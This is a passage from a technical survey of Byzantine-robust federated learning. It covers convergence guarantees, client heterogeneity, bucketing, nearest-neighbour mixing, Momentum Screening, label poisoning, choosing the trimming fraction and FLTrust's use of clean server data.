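Momentum removes only the noise that changes from round to round. If each client draws minibatches from its own fixed set of n points, uᵢ settles near the gradient over that set. These gradients still differ between clients by order V/√n, however many rounds are averaged. In the theory, this difference is a form of heterogeneity. In the example with 100 parameters and 1,000 points per client, it leaves a malicious term of up to 0.35 · 0.32 ≈ 0.11.

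### Guarantees for a single training run

The momentum theorems of Karimireddy and colleagues and of Allouah and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient norm, which is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the training. A server usually trains a large model only once. If the expectation is at most E, Markov's inequality implies that the squared gradient norm in a single run exceeds E/δ with probability at most δ.

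For δ = 1%, the limit on the squared gradient is 100 times the bound on its expected value. If the expected squared gradient is at most 0.01, we can be 99% sure only that the gradient's norm is at most 1. Since the bound on the expected squared gradient falls as 1/√T, offsetting this factor of 100 would take 10,000 times as many rounds. High-probability guarantees that are proved directly usually depend on δ only through log(1/δ). However, they require a limit on rare large deviations, which must come from stronger noise assumptions or from the algorithm itself.

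Islamov and colleagues use a stronger assumption, sub-Gaussian noise. Their method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, combines robust aggregation with differential privacy, under which replacing one data point changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε), apart from a small additional probability. To achieve this, each client clips its update (shortens it if it exceeds a set length) and then adds random noise. The method also uses two kinds of momentum.

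Their high-probability guarantee covers non-convex losses and does not require bounded gradients, which many earlier privacy analyses assumed. The remaining error includes a privacy-noise term of order √d/(ε·√(m − q)), which increases with stronger privacy and larger models and decreases with more honest clients. Their overview of ten private or robust methods lists three with high-probability guarantees, all of which rely on a sub-Gaussian assumption. The other seven have guarantees in expectation.

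### Clipping when the variance may be infinite

For heavier tails, clipping can replace the noise assumption. In 2026, Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, proved a high-probability guarantee that does not need a finite variance. (Tao's 2023 paper with Cui still required one for each coordinate.) They assume that for some tail index h above 1 and at most 2,

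E‖∇f(w; z)‖ʰ ≤ Gʰ

and that the noise satisfies the same inequality. With h = 2 this is a variance bound, and for smaller h the variance may be infinite. The condition also limits the population gradient to a length of G everywhere, which rules out linear regression on an unbounded parameter space.

One round works as follows.

1. Each honest client computes the gradient at one random data point and shortens it to length τ if it is longer.
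2. The client updates its momentum with the clipped gradient and sends the result.
3. The server applies a robust aggregation rule and moves the model by a fixed distance η in the opposite direction, however long the aggregated vector is.

Clipping introduces a bias of at most Gʰ/τ^(h−1), and the clipped gradient has an expected squared length of at most Gʰ·τ^(2−h). If h = 1.5 and G = 1, a threshold of 100 limits the bias to 0.1 and the expected squared length to 10. Raising the threshold to 10,000 lowers the bias bound to 0.01 but raises the bound on the expected squared length to 100. Momentum averages out the remaining noise, so the best threshold grows as the momentum parameter a gets smaller.

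The fixed step length makes the rest of the proof deterministic. If the aggregated vector is at most e away from the population gradient, then

F(w′) ≤ F(w) − η·‖∇F(w)‖ + 2ηe + L_F·η²/2

in every run and not only on average. It remains to show that e is small in all rounds with high probability. Tao and colleagues conclude that the average gradient length over T rounds is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

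( (1/m + √κ)/T )^((h−1)/(3h−2)) + √κ·H

Here H measures heterogeneity and is zero if all honest clients have the same distribution. (The assumption as written bounds the squared spread of the clients' expected gradients by H, but the proofs use H².) The second term remains however long training lasts, and its order is the best possible if κ is of order α. The rate at which the first term falls depends strongly on h.

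| Tail index h | Exponent | Factor in T that halves the first term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1/5 | 32 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 | 256 |
| 1.1 | 1/13 | 8,192 |

The exponent for h = 2 matches Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the squared gradient by a multiple of 1/√T. Without malicious clients, the dependence on m and T is the best possible for every h. With malicious clients, the high-probability bound contains 1/m + √κ, while an analysis in expectation gives 1/m + κ. The high-probability bound therefore requires about 2.7 times as many rounds as the bound in expectation for 100 clients and κ = 0.125, and about 29 times as many for 10,000 clients and κ = 0.001.

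Tao and colleagues also found that heavy-tailed noise lowered the accuracy of three existing robust methods on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with light-tailed noise. Standard momentum training sometimes collapsed suddenly even without malicious clients, and robust aggregation largely prevented this.

In a second version of the algorithm, clients clip the momentum instead of each gradient. Tao and colleagues state the same rate for it, but their proof depends on a lemma that is false in general. The lemma bounds E‖uᵢ‖ʰ by a^(h−1)·Gʰ, which implies that the momentum becomes arbitrarily short as a approaches zero. But if every gradient is the same vector of length G, the momentum also approaches length G, for any value of a. With h = 2 and a = 0.01, the lemma would limit it to 0.1·G. The proof wrongly replaces the h-th power of a sum with the sum of the h-th powers, which is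 smaller when h is above 1 and the vectors point the same way. The guarantee for clipping each gradient does not use this lemma, so it is the safer choice for now.

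## Allowing honest clients to have different data

The term √κ·H in Tao and colleagues' high-probability bound comes from heterogeneity. People type different words on their phones, and hospitals treat different patients, so honest clients' gradients would differ even if every client had unlimited data.

Let Fᵢ(w) be the expected loss on client i's own distribution. The server's objective is now to minimise F(w), the average of Fᵢ(w) over the honest clients, so the population gradient ∇F(w) is the average of the honest clients' expected gradients.

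### Where the proofs use identical distributions

Most of the proofs use the assumption when they limit how far one honest client can be from the population gradient.

- In the trimmed mean's proof, the largest honest deviation s shrinks as 1/√n. If client i's numbers scatter around their own mean μᵢ, then s is about |μᵢ − μ| for the most unusual client, however large n is.
- The median's proof compares the honest numbers with a single normal distribution around μ. With different means, the numbers can form several clusters, and there may be none near μ.
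- The lemma for the geometric median needs a radius r around the population gradient that contains most of the vectors. This radius now has to cover the differences between clients.
- The spectral filter's threshold is proportional to σ²/n. Honest clients with unusual data exceed it, so the filter discards them.

The robustness coefficient κ does not depend on the assumption. Only the honest vectors' spread changes.

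### A median that ignores a third of the clients

Suppose there are 90 honest clients and no malicious ones. In one coordinate, 60 clients have an expected gradient of 0, and the other 30, who write in another language, have an expected gradient of 3. The population gradient is therefore 1. Each client reports its average gradient over n data points, and the noise at each point is normal with standard deviation 1. When the two groups are well separated, the median of the 90 reported values is the upper quartile of the larger group, which is about 0.67/√n.

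| Data points per client | Median | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

More local data makes the median worse because it separates the groups more clearly. If the two groups' expected losses are w²/2 and (w + 3)²/2, their gradients at w = 0 are 0 and 3, as in the example. With plenty of data, training with the median ends near w = 0, which minimizes the larger group's expected loss, but the average loss is lowest at w = −1.

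Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, observed this failure with 20 honest clients and no attacker. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, the coordinate-wise median's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.4%, the geometric median's from 98.6% to 82.6% and Krum's from 98.0% to 89.9%. Plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. Larger minibatches prevent a similar failure when the data are identically distributed, but they do not help here.

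In the mimic attack, all malicious clients make the imbalance worse by copying the messages of one honest client, so the server cannot recognise them. With five malicious clients out of 25 and heterogeneous data, accuracy was 92.7% for the plain average, 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for Krum. With identically distributed data, all four methods stayed above 90%.

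### Mean and uniform heterogeneity

There are two common ways to measure how much honest clients differ. Mean heterogeneity ζ_mean limits the average squared distance from the population gradient, and uniform heterogeneity ζ_max limits the largest distance:

average of ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² over the honest clients ≤ ζ²_mean

‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ ζ_max for every honest client i

Both must hold at every model w. In the example with two groups, the distances are 1 for 60 clients and 2 for 30 clients, so ζ²_mean = 2 and ζ_max = 2.

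The ratio ζ_max/ζ_mean depends more on the type of heterogeneity than on its strength. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, illustrate this with 20 clients that hold images from ten classes. If 19 clients hold random samples and one holds a single class, the ratio is large. If the 19 clients had identical gradients, the ratio would be √19 ≈ 4.4, the maximum for 20 clients. If every client instead holds two random classes, the data is still very heterogeneous, but the ratio is much smaller. Murata and colleagues measured ratios of roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks.

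### The error that remains

Suppose each client averages n points, and the gradient at one point has variance V². The expected mean squared spread of the honest vectors is then at most about ζ²_mean + V²/n. By the definition of κ, the expected squared distance between the aggregated gradient and the honest average is at most

κ·(ζ²_mean + V²/n)

In the example with 100 parameters and 1,000 points per client, V²/n is 0.1. If ζ²_mean is 1, unlimited local data would reduce the spread only from 1.1 to 1.

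With exact local gradients, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the model with the shortest aggregated gradient satisfies

‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 4κζ²_mean + 4L_F·(F(w⁰) − min F)/T

Only the second term disappears with further training. The trimmed mean has the smallest possible κ, α/(1 − 2α), so its remaining error is of order αζ²_mean. At α = 0.1, the limit is half of ζ²_mean. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, the limit is of order ζ²_mean even with a single malicious client.

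No algorithm can achieve an error bound of lower order than αζ²_mean, because the server cannot distinguish an unusual honest client from a malicious one. Suppose 90 of 100 clients report the gradient w and the other ten report w − D. As in the example behind the lower limit on κ, the malicious clients may be these ten or ten of the 90. The server receives the same reports either way, but the best model is w = 0 if these ten are malicious and w = D/9 if ten of the 90 are.

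The server receives the same messages from the same clients in both cases. Whatever model it returns, the population gradient there is at least D/18 long in one of them. In the second case ζ²_mean is 8D²/81, so the squared gradient is at least ζ²_mean/32. For a general α, the same calculation gives

α/(4(1 − 2α)) · ζ²_mean

which is a sixteenth of the trimmed mean's guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order.

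In the lower bound for identically distributed data, the two indistinguishable distributions move closer together as n grows. When honest clients have different data, the two cases are equally far apart for every n, so increasing n does not lower the bound. Momentum does not help either, because an unusual honest client sends the same kind of gradient in every round.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

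The median, the geometric median and Krum can achieve an error of order αζ²_mean if the server first makes the vectors more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues propose doing this by bucketing, which averages the vectors within groups of s clients. Bucketing resembles Chen and colleagues' batches, but the server draws new random groups in every round and can apply any robust rule to the averages.

Without malicious clients, averaging in buckets of three corrects the median in the two-group example. About 29% of the buckets average 0, 45% average 1, and the rest average 2 or 3, so the median of the 30 bucket averages is almost always 1.

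Karimireddy and colleagues show that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but it can also raise the fraction of spoiled buckets to as much as sα. This fraction must stay below 1/2 for the geometric median and below 1/4 for Krum, so if α is 0.1, s can be 4 for the geometric median and 2 for Krum. The largest allowed s is proportional to 1/α, so the expected squared error can fall from order ζ²_mean to order ζ²_mean/s, which is order αζ²_mean. The proven bound for the coordinate-wise median has an additional factor of d, which Karimireddy and colleagues suspect comes from how they measure the noise.

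This guarantee holds on average over the random assignment of clients to buckets. Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky draw can put similar clients together. The buckets then differ from one another as much as the clients did, while the share of malicious buckets may be s times the share of malicious clients.

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no randomness. The server replaces each vector with the average of its m − q nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. Any two of these neighbourhoods share at least m − 2q vectors, or 80 of 90 when ten of 100 clients are malicious, so the averages are much more alike than the original vectors. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing always reduces the honest vectors' variance to a multiple of α times its original value. All three rules then have a κ of order α.

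If ten malicious clients join the two groups in the example, the median without mixing is about 0 whatever they send. With mixing, extreme values have no effect, because no honest client has them among its 90 nearest neighbours. Every honest value becomes 1, and so does the median. The most harmful malicious value is just above −3, which is slightly closer to the larger group's values than the 3s are. The ten malicious values then replace ten of the 3s in the larger group's averages, and the median falls to about 0.33. The error is 0.67, compared with 1 without mixing.

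The trimmed mean does not need this preparation. In this example, it stays between 0.75 and 1.125 under every attack. Mixing also requires computing the distances between all pairs of vectors, which takes about m²d operations, while bucketing requires almost no computation.

### A smaller error under uniform heterogeneity

A bound on mean heterogeneity allows a small group of honest clients to differ greatly from the rest. A fraction α of them can be about ζ_mean/√α away from the others, which moves the average by about √α·ζ_mean. A bound on uniform heterogeneity limits every client's distance from the average, so the same fraction can move the average only by about α·ζ_max. In the lower-bound example, D can then be at most 9ζ_max/8, and the unavoidable squared gradient is ζ²_max/256. In general, it is of order α²ζ²_max.

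Murata and colleagues prove this lower bound and match it with a method called Momentum Screening, in which clients send momentum vectors to the server.

1. It keeps a vector if at least half of all received vectors, including the vector itself, lie within a distance τ of it.
2. It returns the plain average of the vectors it kept.

Suppose any two honest vectors are at most τ apart. Honest clients are in the majority, so all their vectors pass. A malicious vector that passes is within τ of an honest vector, which is within τ of the honest average, so the malicious vector is at most 2τ from that average. Malicious vectors make up at most a fraction α of those kept, so they shift the result by at most 2ατ. Once momentum has averaged out most of the noise, τ need only be about 2ζ_max, so the squared error is of order α²ζ²_max.

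This is better than αζ²_mean if

α ≤ (ζ_mean/ζ_max)²

apart from constants. The limit on α is 25% for a ratio of 2, 11% for a ratio of 3, and 5% if one of 20 honest clients is the only unusual one. The guarantee holds with high probability but requires sub-Gaussian noise and a τ that suits ζ_max.

In one coordinate, the trimmed mean also has a squared error of order α²ζ²_max, because its error is at most βζ_max/(1 − 2β). This order does not hold with many coordinates. Suppose the 90 honest clients form nine groups of ten, and each client sends a vector with a 1 in its group's coordinate and 0 in the other eight. The ten malicious clients send zeros. The trimmed mean drops all ten 1s in every coordinate and returns the zero vector, an error of 0.33, or 0.35ζ_max. Momentum Screening keeps all 100 vectors and has an error of 0.033.

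Murata and colleagues tested six rules with 20 clients, three of them malicious. Half of each honest client's data was a random sample, and the other half came from images sorted by class. For a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy across five attacks was 82.8% with Momentum Screening, 40.6% with Krum with bucketing, and 22.7% with centred clipping. It was about 20% with the plain average and with the median and geometric median, both of which used bucketing. Murata and colleagues used the same threshold τ for all attacks but chose it separately for each model and data set.

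### Learning the clients' weights

Most robust rules give equal weight to all the clients they keep, even if most of the remaining data belongs to a few classes. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* describes FedLAW, which treats the weights as variables and optimises them together with the model. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, no weight exceeds a fixed limit, and only a fixed number of clients can have a non-zero weight.

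In each round, clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current client weights to compute a trial model. The clients then return their losses and gradients at this trial model. The server raises the weights of clients whose losses are low and whose gradients agree with the trial step, then uses the new weights to update the model. Each update requires two exchanges with the clients.

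The paper's bound on the error of the expected aggregated gradient has four sources:

- differences between the honest clients' expected losses, divided by the step size
- differences between their expected gradients, in both direction and length
- chance differences between clients because each has a finite data set
- minibatch noise, which falls as the minibatch grows.

The proof assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce approximately by clipping. The resulting bound is still large. The direction of the gradients alone contributes at least

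( 2√q + 2q/√(m − q) )·ζ_mean

which is 8.4ζ_mean for ten malicious clients out of 100. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is 0.35ζ_mean. At a fixed malicious fraction, FedLAW's bound also grows as √m.

The experiments, with 200 clients of which 10% to 40% were malicious, are more encouraging than the bound. When 40% of clients were malicious and flipped labels on moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and the best competing method reached 62.2%. FedLAW's lead was smaller (59.4% against 56.2%) when the malicious clients reversed their gradients and the data was more heterogeneous. Under an attack with small, hidden perturbations, it performed only about as well as the strongest alternatives.

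### Heterogeneity in regression

A fixed ζ_mean is unrealistic for some simple models, such as linear regression, where honest gradients can move further apart as the model moves away from the optimum. A more flexible condition limits the mean squared distance to at most ζ²_mean + B²·‖∇F(w)‖². *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result that robust training is possible under this condition only if α is below 1/(2 + B²). The upper bound in the same work requires κB² < 1.

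Toso and colleagues calculate the heterogeneity from the data instead of assuming it. Client i has a true model wᵢ*, and all clients' features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With squared loss, the expected gradient is 2(w − wᵢ*), so the differences between clients do not depend on w. With n fresh points per round, each client's sample covariance deviates slightly from the true one. This adds a part that grows with the gradient, but its coefficient B² is only of order 1/n. If n is large enough, any fixed κ is allowed, and the average squared gradient settles at about

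κ·Γ + a term of order 1/n

where Γ is the average squared distance between two honest clients' true models. They prove a similar result for nonlinear regression under further conditions on the loss.

The required number of points, n, grows as R⁴, where R is the theorem's limit on the length of every feature vector. If each feature has variance 1, R² is at least d, so n grows at least as d². With 100 features, 90 honest clients, 1,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1%, each client needs about 217,000 fresh points per round, times a constant that the paper does not specify.

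More data also does not remove B² if clients have different feature variances. Suppose a one-parameter model has feature variance 1 for half of the honest clients and 3 for the others. If all honest clients share the same true model w*, their expected gradients are 2(w − w*) and 6(w − w*). The average is 4(w − w*), and each client's gradient is 2|w − w*| away from it. Therefore B² = 1/4 for any n, and the malicious fraction must stay below 44%.

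### Sharing only part of the model

The lower bound of order αζ²_mean applies when one model has to serve every client. It does not apply if all honest gradients vanish at the same point, as Karimireddy and colleagues note for models large enough to fit all the honest data. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) create a similar situation by splitting the model. All clients share a representation that turns the input into a list of features, and each client has its own linear head that turns these features into a prediction. In every round, each client fits its head to one batch of data and computes the representation gradient on another. The server aggregates only the representation gradients.

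If one representation suits all clients and each has a suitable head, the expected gradient at the right representation is zero for every honest client. The error bound therefore has no permanent heterogeneity term, and its terms shrink with more rounds or more data per client. The theorem assumes that training starts and stays close to the right representation, that clients fit their heads exactly and use fresh data, and that κ is below a limit that depends on the problem.

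Toso and colleagues compared personal heads with a single shared model, applying nearest-neighbour mixing before Krum or the trimmed mean. With 50 honest and five malicious clients per round, personal heads raised average local accuracy by 38 to 42 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where each client had two of the ten classes, and by 19 to 22 points on handwritten characters grouped by writer. For exam scores at 139 schools, with 20 honest and five malicious clients per round, personal heads reduced the squared prediction error by 3.5% to 17.7%. The CIFAR-10 gain overstates the improvement in robustness, because a client with two classes can use its own head to specialise in them, which makes the task easier even without an attacker.

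### When the plain mean is better

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies weaker attackers. The malicious clients have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol, as when email users mark spam as harmless. The paper assumes that each poisoned client's expected gradient is at most A away from the population gradient. The plain mean gives these clients a total weight of α, so its error is at most αA.

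For a rule that must withstand arbitrary vectors, the guaranteed error relative to ζ_max cannot be smaller than α/(1 − 2α)·ζ_max as long as α is below 1/3. The plain mean therefore has a better guarantee whenever

A < ζ_max/(1 − 2α)

At α = 0.1, this means A < 1.25ζ_max. Peng and colleagues also prove that every algorithm that treats all clients alike has a squared error of at least order α²·min(A², ζ²_max), so the plain mean's error has the best possible order when A is at most of order ζ_max. They show that this condition on A holds for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, if the features are non-negative and similar in size across clients, each honest client has data from only one class, and no two honest clients share a class.

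The following table uses the earlier example with two groups, where the correct result is 1. All ten malicious clients send the same value, and local noise is negligible. Momentum Screening uses τ = 3.

| Value sent | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Median after mixing | Momentum Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
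| −1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| −100 | −9.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first three rows, A is at most ζ_max = 2. The plain mean's largest error in these rows is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the trimmed mean, although the trimmed mean is better in the first row. The last row violates Peng and colleagues' assumption, and the plain mean fails there. The worst-case theorems allow this row, so they do not contradict Peng and colleagues' result. Momentum Screening gives the same result as the plain mean when the malicious values are plausible and discards those values when they are not.

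Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. When they trained softmax regression on handwritten digits, the plain mean was clearly the least accurate rule for identically distributed data. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' wrong-label test, since ζ_max is small for such data and A is not. When each client had a single digit, A and ζ_max were about equal and the plain mean was the most accurate rule. Every rule was still less accurate than training without an attack, partly because the poisoned client had the only images of its digit.

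A server can rely on the plain mean only if it knows that malicious clients can only change their data. In Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with the large network, the plain mean reached 85.0% accuracy when malicious clients flipped their labels, slightly above Momentum Screening's 84.6%. When the same number of clients instead sent vectors designed to hide a small, consistent bias, the plain mean's accuracy fell to 19.2%, while Momentum Screening reached 83.3%.

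## Setting the rule when the malicious fraction is unknown or above one half

Most guarantees so far assume that the server has a correct upper bound on the number of malicious clients and that this bound is below half of all clients. In practice the server has to guess this bound. Let q̂ be the number of malicious clients it assumes and q the true number. The trimmed mean then uses the trimming fraction β = q̂/m.

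### The cost of a wrong trimming fraction

Yin and colleagues require β to be at least α. If the server underestimates the number of malicious clients by even one, the error can be unbounded. Suppose it sets β = 0.1 for 100 clients, but 11 of them are malicious and all send the same huge number x. The trimmed mean drops ten copies of x and the ten lowest honest numbers, then averages the remaining 80. One of these is x, so the attacker can shift the result by 1,000 by sending about 80,000, and can shift it further by sending a larger number.

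In general, malicious clients keep a weight of (q − q̂)/(m − 2q̂) in the average. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and q̂ = 10, this is 12.5%, compared with 20% for the plain mean.

If β is above α, the error stays bounded, but the bound grows with β. The table shows this for 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The second and third columns use the earlier example with 1,000 points per client and normal noise. The last column uses the two honest groups from the previous section, where 60 clients send 0, 30 send 3 and the correct result is 1.

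| β | Bound, identical data | Actual shift, identical data | Largest error, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | none | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.0067 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0051 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.0047 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.0045 | 1.00 |

With identical data and normal noise, trimming too much weakens the attack because it makes the trimmed mean more like the median. Only sampling error rises, and only slightly. When honest clients fall into two groups with different data, extra trimming removes honest clients that should count toward the average. At β = 0.3, an attacker can make the rule exclude the smaller group completely.

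A server that samples its clients should set β above the malicious fraction of the whole population. If 10% of a large population is malicious and 100 random clients take part in each round, more than 10 of them are malicious in about 42% of rounds. More than 20 are malicious in only about 0.08% of rounds, so β = 0.2 would be much safer than β = 0.1.

### Bounds for an overestimate

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse this problem for any rule with a robustness coefficient κ. If a rule has some finite coefficient for q̂ malicious clients, they prove that its coefficient for a smaller true number q is at least

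q̂/(m − q − q̂)

In the earlier example of 90 zeros and ten ones, a rule that has to withstand ten malicious clients must return 0. If every client is honest, the correct average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the rule has a squared error of 0.01 even without an attack. The ratio of squared error to variance is 1/9, which equals 10/(100 − 0 − 10).

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the lower limit is 0.125 at q̂ = 10, 0.29 at q̂ = 20 and 0.8 at q̂ = 40. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit.

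The trimmed mean does better, attaining the limit exactly. If all malicious numbers are huge, the rule averages the honest numbers that remain after removing the q̂ lowest and the q̂ − q highest. Removing the highest numbers can only lower this average, so the upward shift is at most the shift from removing only the q̂ lowest. By the variance argument used earlier for q̂ = q, the square of the upward shift is at most q̂/(m − q − q̂) times the honest variance. The same argument bounds the downward shift.

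The trade-off carries over to training. Suppose 20 of 100 honest clients have a loss with its minimum at −1 and the other 80 have an equally curved loss with its minimum at 0. The average loss is lowest at −0.2. A rule that must withstand 20 malicious clients has to follow the 80 that agree, so training ends at 0 instead, at least if the step size is small enough for it to converge. With the same construction, Chen, Zhang and Huang show that the average squared gradient can stay at

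q̂/(m − q − q̂) · ζ²_mean

however long training lasts. Their upper bound is 90κζ²_mean plus a term that falls as T^(−2/3). With the best κ, it has the same order as the lower bound. Both results allow clients to take several local steps per round, but they assume exact local gradients. With identical data, ζ_mean is zero and this permanent cost disappears.

If the server underestimates the malicious fraction, training can diverge even when every honest client has the same loss, w²/2. This can happen with the trimmed mean when malicious clients send values that grow from round to round. It does not apply to rules such as the median, which have no setting that the server could get wrong.

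### Experiments with wrong estimates

Chen, Zhang and Huang trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean and 16 clients. They ran it with no malicious clients and with four that sent random Gaussian vectors. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the most and least heterogeneous data they tried.

| q̂ | q = 0, most heterogeneous | q = 0, least heterogeneous | q = 4, most heterogeneous | q = 4, least heterogeneous |
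|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. With four malicious clients, underestimating their number by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by two points on the least heterogeneous data and 11 on the most heterogeneous. A server that is unsure of the number should therefore overestimate it, unless its clients' data differ greatly. These figures come from one rule and one crude attack, so they are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in other settings.

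*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) found much less sensitivity. With 20% of the data corrupted, most estimators, including the trimmed mean, performed almost the same as the assumed fraction varied from 1% to 46%. One method got worse when the assumed fraction was too low. The result for the trimmed mean cannot hold in general, because at an assumed fraction of 1% the trimmed mean keeps most of the corrupted values, and an attacker can make those arbitrarily large. One of the filters tested was insensitive because, when the assumed fraction is lower, it removes fewer points in each pass but runs more passes, until it no longer detects corruption.

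### Which rules need an estimate

| Rule | Setting that depends on the malicious fraction |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | None |
| Geometric median of the clients' gradients | None |
| Huber-loss aggregator | None, but its threshold depends on the noise |
| Momentum Screening | None, but its threshold depends on heterogeneity |
| Trimmed mean | Trimming fraction β |
| Krum | Number of neighbours in the score |
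| Geometric median of batches | Number of batches, which must exceed 2q |
| Bucketing | Bucket size |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Number of vectors in each average |
| Spectral filter of Zhu and colleagues | Variance threshold |
| RandEigen | Limits on the number of passes and removed gradients |

If the server knows the noise level, it can often adapt a rule that relies on an estimate of the malicious fraction to work without one. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for converting a robust estimator that needs a tight limit on the corrupt fraction into one that needs no limit and has essentially the same accuracy.

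A simple procedure shows why this is possible. The server runs the rule for every plausible q̂ and draws a ball around each result, with the error bound for that q̂ as its radius. It then picks the smallest q̂ whose ball intersects the balls of all larger values. If the bounds hold, every ball with q̂ ≥ q contains the population gradient, so q passes this test and the server picks q or a smaller value. The chosen ball intersects the ball for q and is no larger, so the distance from the chosen result to the population gradient is at most three times the error bound for q. In the example with identical data, this limit is about 0.21, compared with 0.93 for a server that cautiously sets β = 0.4.

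This is consistent with the trade-off proved by Chen, Zhang and Huang. With a finite κ, the rule must return exactly 0 for 90 zeros and ten ones, because the definition does not account for how much honest gradients normally differ. A server that knows their usual spread can return a value between 0 and 1.

### Why one half is the limit

Estimating the malicious fraction doesn't help if half the clients are malicious. Suppose 50 clients always report w, the gradient of w²/2, and the other 50 always report w − D, the gradient of (w − D)²/2. The best model is 0 if the first 50 are honest and D if the other 50 are. The server receives the same messages from the same clients in both cases, so its model is at least D/2 away from the best one in at least one case. The attacker can choose any D, so the error has no upper bound.

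More data, more rounds or a record of each client's past behaviour would not help, because both groups behave consistently. Below one half, the server can follow the majority, but the smallest possible κ, q/(m − 2q), rises as the malicious fraction approaches one half. With 100 clients, it is 2 at q = 40 and 24.5 at q = 49, and at q = 50 the denominator is zero.

The server needs information that did not come from the clients to get past this limit. Methods for a malicious majority typically use an additional clean data set, according to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), which also uses one. *ByGARS* (2020) uses such a data set to calculate a reputation score for each client, and includes a test with one honest client and seven attackers.

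### How FLTrust uses clean data

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small data set of its own, called the root dataset. For digit recognition, for example, it could pay people to label 100 images. In each round, the server computes a gradient g₀ on this data and aggregates the clients' gradients gᵢ as follows.

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between each client's gradient and its own: cᵢ = gᵢ·g₀/(‖gᵢ‖·‖g₀‖).
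2. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the client's trust score.
3. It rescales every client's gradient to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled gradients, weighted by trust score.

As a formula, the aggregated gradient is

g = ( Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0)·(‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖)·gᵢ ) / Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0)

A client that sends the opposite of the server's gradient g₀ scores zero, however long its vector is. A client whose vector is 60 degrees from g₀ scores 0.5, and multiplying that vector by a million does not change its influence. The average excludes g₀ itself, which would always score 1 even though it comes from very little data.

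The method does not take the number of malicious clients as a parameter. However, Chen, Zhang and Huang object that a server cannot always keep representative samples, which may resemble the clients' private data.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Cao and colleagues state a convergence theorem for any number of malicious clients. It covers clients that take one step per round, and it rests on three assumptions:

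- The population loss is strongly convex with constant μ, and L limits how quickly its gradient changes. (These constants were λ and L_F in the section on training rounds.) The sample gradients satisfy a similar limit with high probability.
- The gradient noise at the best model w* is sub-exponential in every direction v of length 1. That is, E[exp(ξ·∇f(w*)·v)] ≤ exp(σ₁²ξ²/2) for |ξ| ≤ 1/γ₁. The noise in the change of the gradient between w* and another model, divided by the distance between them, satisfies the same condition with constants σ₂ and γ₂.
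- The honest clients' data and the clean data all come independently from the same distribution.

If the clean data set has n₀ points, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ·‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12ηΔ₁/ρ

ρ = 1 − ( √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24ηΔ₂ + 2ηL )

Δ₁ = σ₁·√( 2·(d·log 6 + log(3/δ))/n₀ )

Δ₂ also falls roughly as √(d/n₀). Neither α nor the number of clients appears in the bound, only the amount of clean data.

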